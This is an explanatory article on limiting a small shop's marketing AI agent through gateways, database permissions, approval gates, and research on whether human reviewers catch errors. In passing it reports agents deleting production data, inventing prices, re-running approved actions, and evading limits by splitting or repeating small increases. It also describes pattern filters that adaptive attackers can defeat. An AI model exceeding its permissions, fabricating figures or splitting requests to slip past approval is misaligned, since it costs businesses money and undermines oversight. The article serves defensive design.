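Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three popular kits for building agents, which found that all three control which tools an agent receives but none checks the values in a call by default. The shop's $240 and $24,000 budgets use the same tool on the same campaign, so controlling access to the tool can't allow one and block the other.

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and an API and allows, blocks or holds each tool call. When the agent asks to change a budget, the gateway receives the tool's name, the campaign's identifier and the new amount. A rule that checks only the tool's name must permit or forbid all such changes, while a rule that checks the amount can permit budgets up to 30,000 cents and refuse one of 2,400,000. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on what information the model has retained.

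Names are also unreliable because a tool can do more than its name suggests. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a system for screening agents' tools, notes that a tool's description may leave out capabilities or side effects. A tool called "update contact" might also notify the customer, so someone has to find out what a tool does before writing a rule for it.

The person who writes the rule can also get the units wrong. If they enter 300, meaning dollars, the gateway refuses every budget above $3 and somebody soon notices. If they convert to cents twice, as the agent did, the ceiling becomes $30,000 and the $24,000 budget passes. This second mistake goes unnoticed until an oversized budget gets through, so the shop should test the rule with a request that ought to fail.

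An agent can get around a percentage limit by making repeated small increases. If the gateway allows increases of up to 20 per cent, an agent that used all 20 of its nightly write actions on the same budget could raise it from $200 to about $7,670 (200 × 1.2²⁰). The gateway therefore also needs a fixed ceiling or a running total. Tests rarely cover such sequences. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a gateway with rules for harmful sequences of calls, acknowledges that its tests of single calls cannot measure how well those rules work.

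### What the Aegis tests measured

Aegis, an open-source gateway with published test results, intercepts each tool call and suspends the agent until it reaches a decision (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). It first extracts all text from the call, including text in nested fields, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database query with a second command hidden in it. The content counts for more than the tool's name, so an attacker cannot disguise a dangerous call by relabelling it. Finally, Aegis applies any rules the business has written, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

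Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues ran against it. It also wrongly flagged six of their 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports less than a millisecond for each rule check in its own gateway. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice these delays, and they are not a good reason to go without a gateway.

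The perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers chose the 48 attacks from known techniques, which the filter's patterns are designed to match. They did not test attackers who study the filter and adapt to it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another gateway whose pattern filter, on its own, caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts in a different test. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Agent-Sentry, which learns what an agent's normal runs look like, stopped 94.3 per cent of otherwise successful attacks on two public benchmarks but also blocked about one harmless run in 20. These systems faced different tests, so their results can't be used to rank them, but they suggest that the score of 48 out of 48 depends heavily on the choice of attacks.

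The false alarms could also be more frequent in marketing. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which appears in many attacks on databases. A marketing agent often writes such queries, for instance to find customers who bought shoes or bags. The operator can make an exception for a particular tool, but this weakens the check on that tool.

More importantly for the shop, the attacks did not include an honest mistake in a well-formed request. None of Aegis's patterns would match a budget of 2400000, because only its size is suspicious. Aegis could still refuse it in its final stage, but only if the shop had written a rule with a maximum. Nian and colleagues conclude only that checking calls before they run is practical, not that one layer of software makes agents safe.

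Aegis also covers only calls that pass through it. An agent with its own copy of the access token can send a request straight to the platform. The shop can prevent this by storing the token in the gateway and giving the agent none.

### What a database can refuse

Databases had controls of this kind long before agents existed. Every program that connects to a database logs in under a role, an account with its own list of privileges. The database owner grants privileges table by table, and in many systems column by column. The agent that marks high-value customers needs to read the sales table and update one column of the customer table. If its role has no other privileges, the database rejects any command to delete customers, whatever the agent's reasons for sending it.

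A database can enforce some rules that an agent's own settings cannot. One instruction in Yan's collection required that a program read a field called portfolio.locked_amount but never write to it. Claude Code's controls match commands and file paths, so none of them could enforce this rule. A database can enforce it with a single setting that lets the program's role read the column but not update it.

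With row-level permissions, a table's owner attaches a condition to the table, and the database adds it to every query from a given role. If the condition is that a customer has agreed to marketing emails, a careless query for "all customers" returns only those who agreed. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, these conditions don't apply to the table's owner by default. They therefore don't restrict an agent that logs in with the owner's account, which is often the one a developer has available.

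A constraint is a condition that every row must meet, such as a discount between 0 and 30 per cent. The database rejects any row that breaks it, whoever sends it. Constraints catch impossible values but not plausible errors, and they do not limit how many rows an agent can change. An agent allowed to mark one customer as high value can mark all 200,000 unless the owner adds a trigger, a small program that the database runs at each change. A trigger can cancel an update that affects too many rows.

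The last protection is a separate test copy, which Replit's agent lacked at SaaStr. PocketOS had one, but a test copy protects the real data only if the agent cannot find the credentials for the live system. Database roles would not have protected PocketOS's data either, because its agent deleted the storage underneath the database through the hosting company.

The shop can also use a constraint to control its advertising. It takes away the agent's advertising token and has the agent enter requested budgets in a table, in a column that accepts only values from 1000 to 30000 cents. A simple program holds the token and sends each accepted value to Meta. The agent still decides how much to spend, but it cannot send Meta a number that the database has not checked.

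### The $24,000 budget against each limit

A limit has to stop the bad request, but it is less useful if it also blocks the good one. The table therefore compares how the limits treat the $24,000 budget and the $240 budget that the agent intended.

| Limit | $24,000 | $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to exceed $300 | Passes | Passes |
| Token with read permission only | Refused | Refused |
| Meta rule withholding budget changes | Refused | Refused |
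| New campaigns start paused | Passes, because this one is already running | Passes |
| Account spending limit | Passes, but spending stops at the limit | Passes |
| Aegis with its attack patterns alone | Passes | Passes |
| Gateway rule with a maximum of 30000 cents | Refused | Passes |
| Table of budgets with a maximum of 30000 cents | Refused | Passes |

Only the gateway rule and the table of budgets can block the mistaken budget change while allowing an ordinary one, and both require a person to set a spending limit in advance. A shop that has not decided how much its agent may spend can still protect itself by giving the agent a read-only token, but then a person has to make every budget change.

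A ceiling of $300 would block a sensible increase to $350 during a sale, but a ceiling of $1,000 would allow a $900 mistake. The shop can reduce both problems by setting a lower threshold, above which the gateway holds the request for a person to review, and a higher one, above which nobody can approve the request that night. Neither threshold would catch an agent that raises the wrong campaign's budget to $240, because that amount is normal.

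## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

An approval gate stops an action from running until an authorised person, the reviewer, accepts it. The shop's gateway could hold every budget change above a certain amount, but the shop still has to choose that amount, and its agent changes more than budgets. Expensive mistakes get through if the gate holds too few actions, but if it holds all 20 of the night's write actions, somebody has to get up early to approve changes worth a few dollars.

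### What makes an action consequential

The money at stake is the easiest thing to estimate, but the amount in the request is a poor guide to it. A mistaken daily budget of $24,000 costs the shop about $1,000 an hour until someone notices, so the loss depends on how closely the shop watches its account. A mistaken $500 refund costs $500 even if someone notices right away.

The number of people reached can matter even when little money moves. A shop that emails the wrong price to one customer can apologise, but if the email goes to 200,000, the shop has to either honour the price or anger a large part of its customer base. A single database command can also change every customer's row, so an approval gate should count the rows affected as well as the commands.

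Some actions cannot be undone by the time anyone notices them. The shop can lower a budget in seconds, but it cannot recover what the platform has already spent. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent cannot roll back a message it has sent or a form it has submitted on a live website. Detecting such actions quickly does little to limit the harm, so a check beforehand is more useful.

The legal consequences of an action often don't depend on how much money it involves. An agent that changes the field recording whether a customer agreed to marketing emails spends nothing, but the shop may then send that customer unwanted emails for months. Accepting a publisher's contract terms and publishing a health claim about a product are similar cases.

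Novelty affects how likely a mistake is more than how large it would be. An agent's first budget change is riskier than its hundredth, even if it has handled reports and customer lists well. A familiar kind of request can also be new in its amount. Even if the shop's agent has set a hundred budgets between $150 and $300, that record is no reason to trust a request for $24,000.

An action can pass all five tests and still lead to one that fails them. When the agent marks customers as "high value", it spends nothing and contacts nobody, and the shop can remove the marks. The email that follows is the consequential action, so a person should approve it before it is sent. The reviewer also needs to see how the agent chose the recipients, since otherwise nobody will examine that choice, which was the most doubtful decision of the night.

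### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can turn these tests into a decision. The gate should hold an action when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q is the chance that the reviewer would catch the mistake, L is the loss before anyone would otherwise notice, and c is the cost of the review and the delay. Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss from letting the action run. Multiplying that by q gives the part of the loss that a review would prevent.

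Suppose that one in a hundred of the agent's actions is wrong, that a reviewer catches 70 per cent of mistakes, and that each review costs $5, which might cover three or four minutes of someone's time and a little profit lost while a good change waits. If the agent mistakenly sets a daily budget of $24,000 and nobody notices for six hours, the loss is about $6,000 if the platform spends evenly. Reviewing a budget change of this size would therefore save an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × $6,000, or $42, compared with the $5 cost of the review.

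| Action, if it is a mistake | Loss before anyone notices | Value of a review | Hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily budget $160 too high for six hours | $40 | $0.28 | No |
| Daily budget of $24,000 for half an hour | $500 | $3.50 | No |
| Email that leads 200 of the wrong customers to use a $10 discount | $2,000 | $14 | Yes |
| Daily budget of $24,000 for six hours | $6,000 | $42 | Yes |

The break-even loss is $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7), or about $714. At $1,000 an hour, the shop loses that much in 43 minutes. On these assumptions, an alert that reliably brings someone to the account within half an hour could replace the review, though it would not help with the email.

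The threshold should also change with the time of day and week. If somebody checks the account every six hours, a review pays for itself only when the budget is at least about $2,860 a day too high. From Friday evening to Monday morning, when a mistake may run for 60 hours, an excess of about $286 a day is enough. A shop that nobody watches at weekends needs a lower approval threshold then, or an agent that makes no budget increases until Monday.

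The 1 per cent is an average over everything the agent does, so it understates the risk of unusual requests. Almost any request from this agent for $24,000 a day would be a mistake. If p is 50 per cent for such requests, the review is worth $2,100, and even the half-hour version in the table is worth holding. The rule accounts for novelty through this higher p. A shop that has already set a hard ceiling would refuse the request without sending it to a reviewer.

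The 70 per cent catch rate is also an assumption, and reviewers may do much worse. If they catch only 20 per cent of mistakes, the break-even loss rises to $2,500, because each review costs the same but prevents less. A careless reviewer should therefore receive fewer actions, and the shop would do better to put its effort into limits that don't depend on anyone's attention.

Delay is sometimes the largest cost. If the $24,000 campaign is already running and the agent asks to pause it, each hour spent waiting for approval costs $1,000. An agent should usually be able to pause a campaign or lower a budget at once, even where an increase has to wait. A mistaken pause loses some sales, but for a campaign of the shop's normal size, the loss by morning is small.

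The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $60,000 as equal to a certain loss of $600, which is wrong for a shop with $40,000 in the bank. It also leaves out harm to customers unless someone includes it in L, and nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on emailing people who have opted out. The shop should hold some actions for approval regardless of the rule's result, including bulk deletions, changes to consent records and anything that could put it out of business.

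### Large changes made in small pieces

Small increases can stay under an approval threshold, just as they can stay under a percentage limit. Suppose the agent raises the daily budgets of ten campaigns by $2,400 each. If nobody notices for six hours, each increase loses $600, which makes a review worth $4.20. That is below the $5 threshold, so all ten go through. Together they lose $6,000, the same as the single $24,000 budget that the gate would have held for approval.

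An agent can bypass an approval limit unintentionally, for example when the advertising tool accepts only one campaign at a time and each campaign falls below the limit. Several agents can also exceed a limit together while each stays within its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two purchasing agents. Each keeps to a limit of one, so together they buy two.

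Applying the rule to a running total solves this problem. After the first increase, the shop has $600 at risk. The second would bring the total to $1,200, which makes a review worth $8.40, so the gate holds it. The reviewer can look at all the remaining increases together. One review of the batch costs much less than ten separate ones, and ten identical increases in a list look more suspicious than any one alone.

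The limit should apply to the total increase since a person last approved the budget. If a limit of $100 in increases per day resets at midnight, the agent can add $3,000 to the daily budget in a month. The total also has to cover every campaign and agent that shares the money. Similar totals work for other actions, such as emails sent to each customer in a week or rows deleted in a day.

Even with a running total, two requests that arrive together can exceed the allowance if the gateway checks both before it records either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the usual remedy, reserving the permission before acting. If two agents try to buy the only item, the first reserves the right to buy it, and the second finds none left. In the shop's case, the gateway would deduct an increase from the remaining allowance before sending the change to Meta, and return the amount if Meta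 refused it.

### How an approval gate works

Many businesses describe a person's approval as part of their process, but the software may not enforce it. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) proposes testing whether a campaign can go live before the person approves it. If it can, the approval step depends on people choosing to follow it.

In a working gate, the agent's request stops at the gateway, which has the only access token. On the shop's bad night, the gateway would have received the campaign's identifier and the value 2400000, detected that the amount was over the threshold, and held the request.

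The gateway then prepares a preview for the reviewer. It reads the current budget from Meta, converts both values into dollars and shows "$200 a day to $24,000 a day". It must use the values in the request, not the agent's description of them, because the agent would describe the change as a rise to $240 and a reviewer who saw only that would reasonably approve it. Brinsa adds that the reviewer needs to see the expected effect and enough detail to object. For a budget, that means the sales and cost figures behind the increase. For an email, it means the text, the discount, the number of recipients and the rule that selected them.

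The reviewer has to be someone with authority over the money or records involved, signed in under their own name. The agent must not be able to approve the action itself. At an industry workshop that Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* covered in May 2026, one group summed up the prevailing view as "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work." A second agent can check the first one's work, but Brinsa warns that their agreement means little if both have misread the objective. For example, two agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake with cents.

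Approval then has to apply only to the exact values the reviewer saw on the screen. The gateway can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes, and store it with the approval. Just before the request runs, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and refuses the request if the two differ. If the reviewer approves 24000 cents and the agent then sends 2400000, the approval doesn't apply. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 282 simulated workflows in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. A control that checked only whether the agent had authority for the original action let every altered request through, while one that tied the approval to the full details stopped them all.

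Emails need particular care because a recipient list can change while its name stays the same. A reviewer may approve a message to "high-value customers" when the group has 400 members, and the agent may add another 40,000 before the message goes out. The fingerprint should therefore cover the recipient list itself.

An approval should also expire. A budget increase that made sense on Monday, after a strong weekend, may be a poor idea by Thursday. The shop might let budget approvals last a few hours and treat unanswered requests as refused. Before running an approved action, the gateway should also check that the situation still matches the preview. If a colleague has since raised the campaign's budget from $200 to $500, the reviewer's decision is no longer a good reason to go ahead.

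The gate has to require new approval after any material change, even one that looks like an improvement. This covers changes that come through the gateway, but not those the platform makes afterwards, such as the ones Meta's AI made to the bookstore's advertisements.

### One approval, several executions

An approval should permit only one execution. This is hard to ensure because agents may repeat a request when a connection drops, a server takes too long to answer, or the agent's software restarts halfway through a task. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that automatic retries and parallel calls help agent systems cope with faults, but undermine the assumption that an agent uses each authorisation exactly once.

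Xu and colleagues describe how this can happen with a payment. A person approves a $500 transfer, the system issues a token that works only once, and the transfer goes through, but the confirmation gets lost on its way back. The agent has no sign that the transfer succeeded, so it asks again. The system still treats the approval as valid and issues a new token, so a second $500 leaves the account under the same approval, even though each token worked only once.

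Xu and colleagues measured how often agents make such repeat requests by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and leaving the agent uncertain whether each action had worked. In 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs, the agent asked for an equivalent action again. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous reply and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that only tracked used tokens issued a new one every time. These rates apply to runs in which something had already gone wrong, not to ordinary actions. But a shop with 20 write actions a night will see many timeouts in a year.

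To prevent an agent from acting twice on one approval, the software should count each use of the approval in a database outside the model's context, where compaction or a restart can't erase the count. Xu and colleagues give each approval one record, tied to the action and to the person's decision. The software marks the record as in use before sending the request. If the agent requests the same action again, the software finds that record and gives no new permission. Once the platform confirms the action, the software marks the record as complete.

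If the software crashes after sending the request, the record shows that the approval is in use but not whether the action happened. The software can safely resend the request only if the receiving service recognises repeats. Both attempts carry the same identifier, known as an idempotency key, and the service returns the first result instead of acting twice. With such a service, the system produced no duplicates in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted it at different points. Duplicates did get through when the service couldn't recognise repeats, so the approval record alone can't guarantee that an email or payment is sent only once.

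Xu and colleagues built two versions of this system, one giving the agent a signed permit and the other keeping everything on the server. Both prevented every duplicate in the tests, so the lasting count appears to matter more than the form of the permit. The bookkeeping took less than a millisecond on average. The system relies on people describing the tools correctly. When the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97 per cent of the security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

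The software must also recognise equivalent requests when their wording differs. Xu and colleagues used rules written for each tool to cut the share of equivalent requests that were missed from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that, after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, split the request or switch to another tool. The second attempt then looks like a new action and goes to the reviewer, who may well approve it. The preview should therefore list any recent similar request whose outcome is unknown.

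Restoring an agent to an earlier state creates a related problem. If an approval is recorded only in the conversation, going back to a point before the action makes the approval look unused. Shah and Kathrotia tested such cases and found that a log of tool calls alone missed them. They too recommend keeping approvals and execution counts in storage that the agent cannot modify.

The shop can avoid some of this trouble by using a budget tool that accepts only the final amount. Setting a budget to $240 twice has the same effect as setting it once, whereas repeating a 20 per cent increase raises the budget again. Emails have no equivalent option, so the shop should check that its email service recognises repeated requests before letting an agent use it.

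### The advertising industry's protocols

Large advertisers face the same questions when their agents negotiate with publishers' agents. IAB Tech Lab, the technical standards body for digital advertising, publishes a framework for these dealings called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). The framework's buyer agent takes a campaign brief, divides the budget, negotiates prices with several sellers and gets a person's approval before it books a deal, according to PPC Land's *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*.

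Version 2.3, released in 2026 about three months after version 2.0, added two checks, one of which is for invented prices. Earlier versions of the agent could make up a price per thousand views when the real figure was missing. The new version has a field that records where each price came from throughout a negotiation, PPC Land reported. A company can use this field to stop the agent from making up minimum prices. It would also help people who review deals, who otherwise couldn't tell an invented price from one a seller had quoted.

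The other check is a "vendor approval gate", which connects to a compliance service that IAB Tech Lab runs with the company SafeGuard Privacy. The gate removes unapproved vendors before the agent considers them and checks again just before a transaction becomes final. The repeat check can catch a change in a vendor's status during a long negotiation. But the gate is off by default, and a company has to supply a verification key to use it. It also compares vendors only with a list and doesn't require a person to approve the particular purchase.

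Neither check would have helped the shop, because Meta would presumably be on any list of approved vendors and a daily budget isn't a negotiated price. Version 2.3 makes it safer for an agent to choose a seller and agree on a price, but a business still needs its own approval step for how much the agent spends.

IAB Tech Lab announced version 3.0 in September, and it is still a draft for public comment. It centres on OpenProposal, a specification that lets sellers describe what they offer and answer a buyer's brief in a form that buying agents can read. Brinsa also cites an article on IAB Tech Lab's site by Alexandra Balashoiu of the advertising exchange Onetag, who writes that AAMP introduces approval gates and price verification for certain commercial actions. A common format could help reviewers make better-informed decisions, because offers that list the same details are easier to compare.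 The benefit depends on adoption, and PPC Land notes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk have differed in their support for the competing frameworks.

### Should a person approve everything?

Elizabeth Harden, head of biddable strategy and activation at the agency WPP Media, thinks a person should be involved in every task. According to Brinsa, she said so on a panel that the advertising exchange Index Exchange hosted and summarised on 13 November 2026. She described an arrangement in which one agent builds a campaign, a second checks it against the rules, and a person who understands the campaign's aims gives final approval.

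Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying* remarks that a misplaced decimal point could be financially catastrophic, and that a person, not the agent, would lose their job over it. Someone who will take the blame has good reason to want to check the figure before the agent acts on it.

Others would let agents do at least some work unattended. On the same panel, Soren Godfrey of Omnicom said that the most sophisticated buyers experiment where the risk is low and build trust before letting agents make budget decisions. The advertising technology company PubMatic goes much further. Buyers have used its system to run more than 120 fully agentic campaigns since January, according to AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic Buys*. Its chief executive, Rajeev Goel, said that some clients are "all in on AI" while others want to review each step, and described them as at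 different stages of maturity. PubMatic sells the system, so it has an interest in treating caution as a phase that customers outgrow. The number of campaigns is evidence that customers are willing to run them, but not that the campaigns went well.

Software suppliers also disagree. Rijo (2026) reported in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* that Klaviyo, which sells marketing software, includes a person's sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide leaves it out. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product sold as an "agent" includes an approval step.

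Most companies still seem to be closer to Harden. In a small IAB Europe survey, 36 of 47 people in the industry said they used no agents day to day, or only agents that people direct or plan alongside, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2026). Of the organisations that offered training, fewer than a quarter covered how to check an agent's autonomous actions and when to intervene, which is worrying if people are meant to be the main safeguard.

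An agent system can combine human approval with specific controls, as WPP's does. Most systems rely either on a person who approves everything or on very specific controls, David Dworin of the advertising technology company Freewheel said at an Advertising Week session, according to Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future, execs work to ward off client rogue fears*. Lauren Wetzel, who oversees WPP's agent development, said in the same article that the company requires approval thresholds and accountable human oversight where an action affects money or launches a campaign. A threshold implies that some actions can go ahead without approval. A person can be responsible for a task and see its results without approving each step.

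Under the approval rule, an agency and a small shop might also reasonably choose differently. Suppose an agency's client spends $100,000 a day. A mistaken 5 per cent increase loses $1,250 in six hours. A review is then worth $8.75 and costs $5, so the agency should hold even this routine change for approval. At the shop, perhaps 18 of the night's 20 actions could lose no more than $40 each. Reviewing those 18 would cost $90 a night and prevent about $5 of losses. The shop should let them run within fixed limits and a running total, and have its reviewer check only the other two.

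Requiring approval for every action makes most sense at the beginning, when nobody knows how often the agent is wrong. The reviewer's corrections in those weeks help replace the assumed 1 per cent error rate with a measured one. WPP expects its own thresholds to change as tests show whether people or agents decide better at each point in the work, Wetzel said in Digiday's *'Humans at the helm, agents in the loop'*. WPP does not plan to share the findings with the wider industry until early 2027.

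## Do the people who approve actually catch errors?

The approval rule was based on an assumption that reviewers catch 70 per cent of mistakes. In recent tests with AI agents, reviewers caught about 14 to 76 per cent, depending on who they were, what they saw and how many requests they had already answered. At the low end, many reviews would cost more than they save.

### Complacency and automation bias

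Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means deferring to a system instead of checking independently, so that people miss problems it did not flag or follow its advice when it is wrong.

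Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also occurred in teams. A shop therefore has little reason to think that telling its reviewer to be careful, or adding a second reviewer, will solve the problem.

Ben Green draws on such research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policy documents on human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green worries more that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency adopts it instead of fixing or rejecting it, and the person overseeing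 it takes the blame.

A business can make the same mistake if it gives an agent wide powers because "someone approves everything". But Green's evidence is mixed, since child welfare staff in one US county did override many of an algorithm's errors. Much of it also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no right answer to check against. An approver can much more easily catch a budget going from $200 to $24,000, but judging whether the agent chose the right "high-value" customers is closer to Green's cases.

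### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 per cent.

Many users also stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

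Growing trust may explain how users approve agents' actions, but there are other explanations. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, includes the caveat that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their existing preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

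A high approval rate does not show that reviewers are careless, because the agent may usually be right. If one request in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. An approval rate of 97 per cent could come from attentive reviewers whose agent makes a bad request 3 per cent of the time.

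### Planted errors

Measuring a reviewer's attention requires knowing which requests are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

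The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it sells. Still, the result matters for the approval rule, because the loss at which a $5 review breaks even rises from about $714 at the assumed catch rate to about $3,680 at 13.6 per cent and $10,000 at 5 per cent.

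Subtler errors can get past people who do check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks provided. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

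In 65 of the 71 attempts, people made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. Rerunning the supplied example could not show whether refunds were handled correctly, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown at once that the balance was not zero. Similarly, a marketing reviewer can proofread an email and click every link without discovering that it is going to the wrong customers. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found a similar shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

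People with more skill in the subject fixed more errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. A shop should therefore prefer a reviewer who knows advertising to one who knows AI tools.

Participants also did better right after a visible failure, fixing 12 of 24 silent faults. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. That second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the older research on complacency.

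A business can test its own reviewers by planting requests it knows are wrong, such as a budget for the wrong campaign, and setting the gateway to discard them even if a reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 52 and 83 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches one error in seven. The business should also count how many good requests the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

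### How marketing staff may differ

Most of this evidence concerns coding, where a request is often a hard-to-read line of commands. Marketing requests can be much plainer, and a reviewer at the shop might see two a night rather than 50 in a session. But developers can test code before accepting it, and there is no equivalent test for a choice of audience.

The closest evidence for marketing staff comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, by spending money, sending or deleting something, or reading private data. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set standing rules of "allow",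 "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

People who were asked to approve every action stopped about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, which is far better than Anthropic's testers did. The group with standing rules stopped only about 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some of these approvals may not have been errors, because a person can be happy with an action they never asked for.

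### Fewer and larger decisions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans and 3 per cent of its individual requests. People evidently engage more with a plan. But they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate does not show that they catch more errors.

The better argument for fewer requests is that people stop reviewing them when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. But reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the average from 18 requests to about 11, and the participants who had these rules stopped fewer unrequested actions.

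Approving a plan would not have helped the shop either, because its agent's plan, a budget of $240, was sensible.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the design of approval screens. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests involving email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contained detailed invoice data and the user had said to send only totals. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

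| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

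Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four points more. Reviewers may also have been unusually suspicious, since half of what they saw was forbidden. None of the displays put an old value next to a new one, so the evidence for showing a change as "$200 to $24,000" is indirect. Showing both values would still take little work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial use show only a single raw command.

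Adding the agent's own explanation can make oversight worse. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar effect when they redesigned the display of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The new display listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the agent had met it and linked to the relevant screenshots. The 12 participants spotted errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. Their average confidence when accepting a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so when that reasoning was wrong, the display could mark an unmet requirement as met.

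Reviewers are better placed to catch errors when they have data from a source other than the agent. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. This supports building the shop's preview from the platform's own figures, but none of these studies isolated the effect of doing so.

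Green considers a related technique promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The shop's reviewer could look at the sales figures, write down a reasonable budget, and only then open the agent's request. This takes longer, so it suits a few large decisions better than many small ones.

### Rotation and sampling

Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, which suggests that rotating reviewers in shorter turns would help. None of the agent studies tried rotation, though, and it could backfire if the person taking over knows less about advertising.

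Sampling means checking some of the actions that ran without approval. It comes too late to prevent the harm, but the reviewer has more time and can see the results. If the shop's reviewer checks five actions a night, or 150 a month, and 1 per cent of actions contain a mistake, the month's sample has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one. None of these studies measured how well people spot errors in a sample, and a bored reviewer may skim it too.

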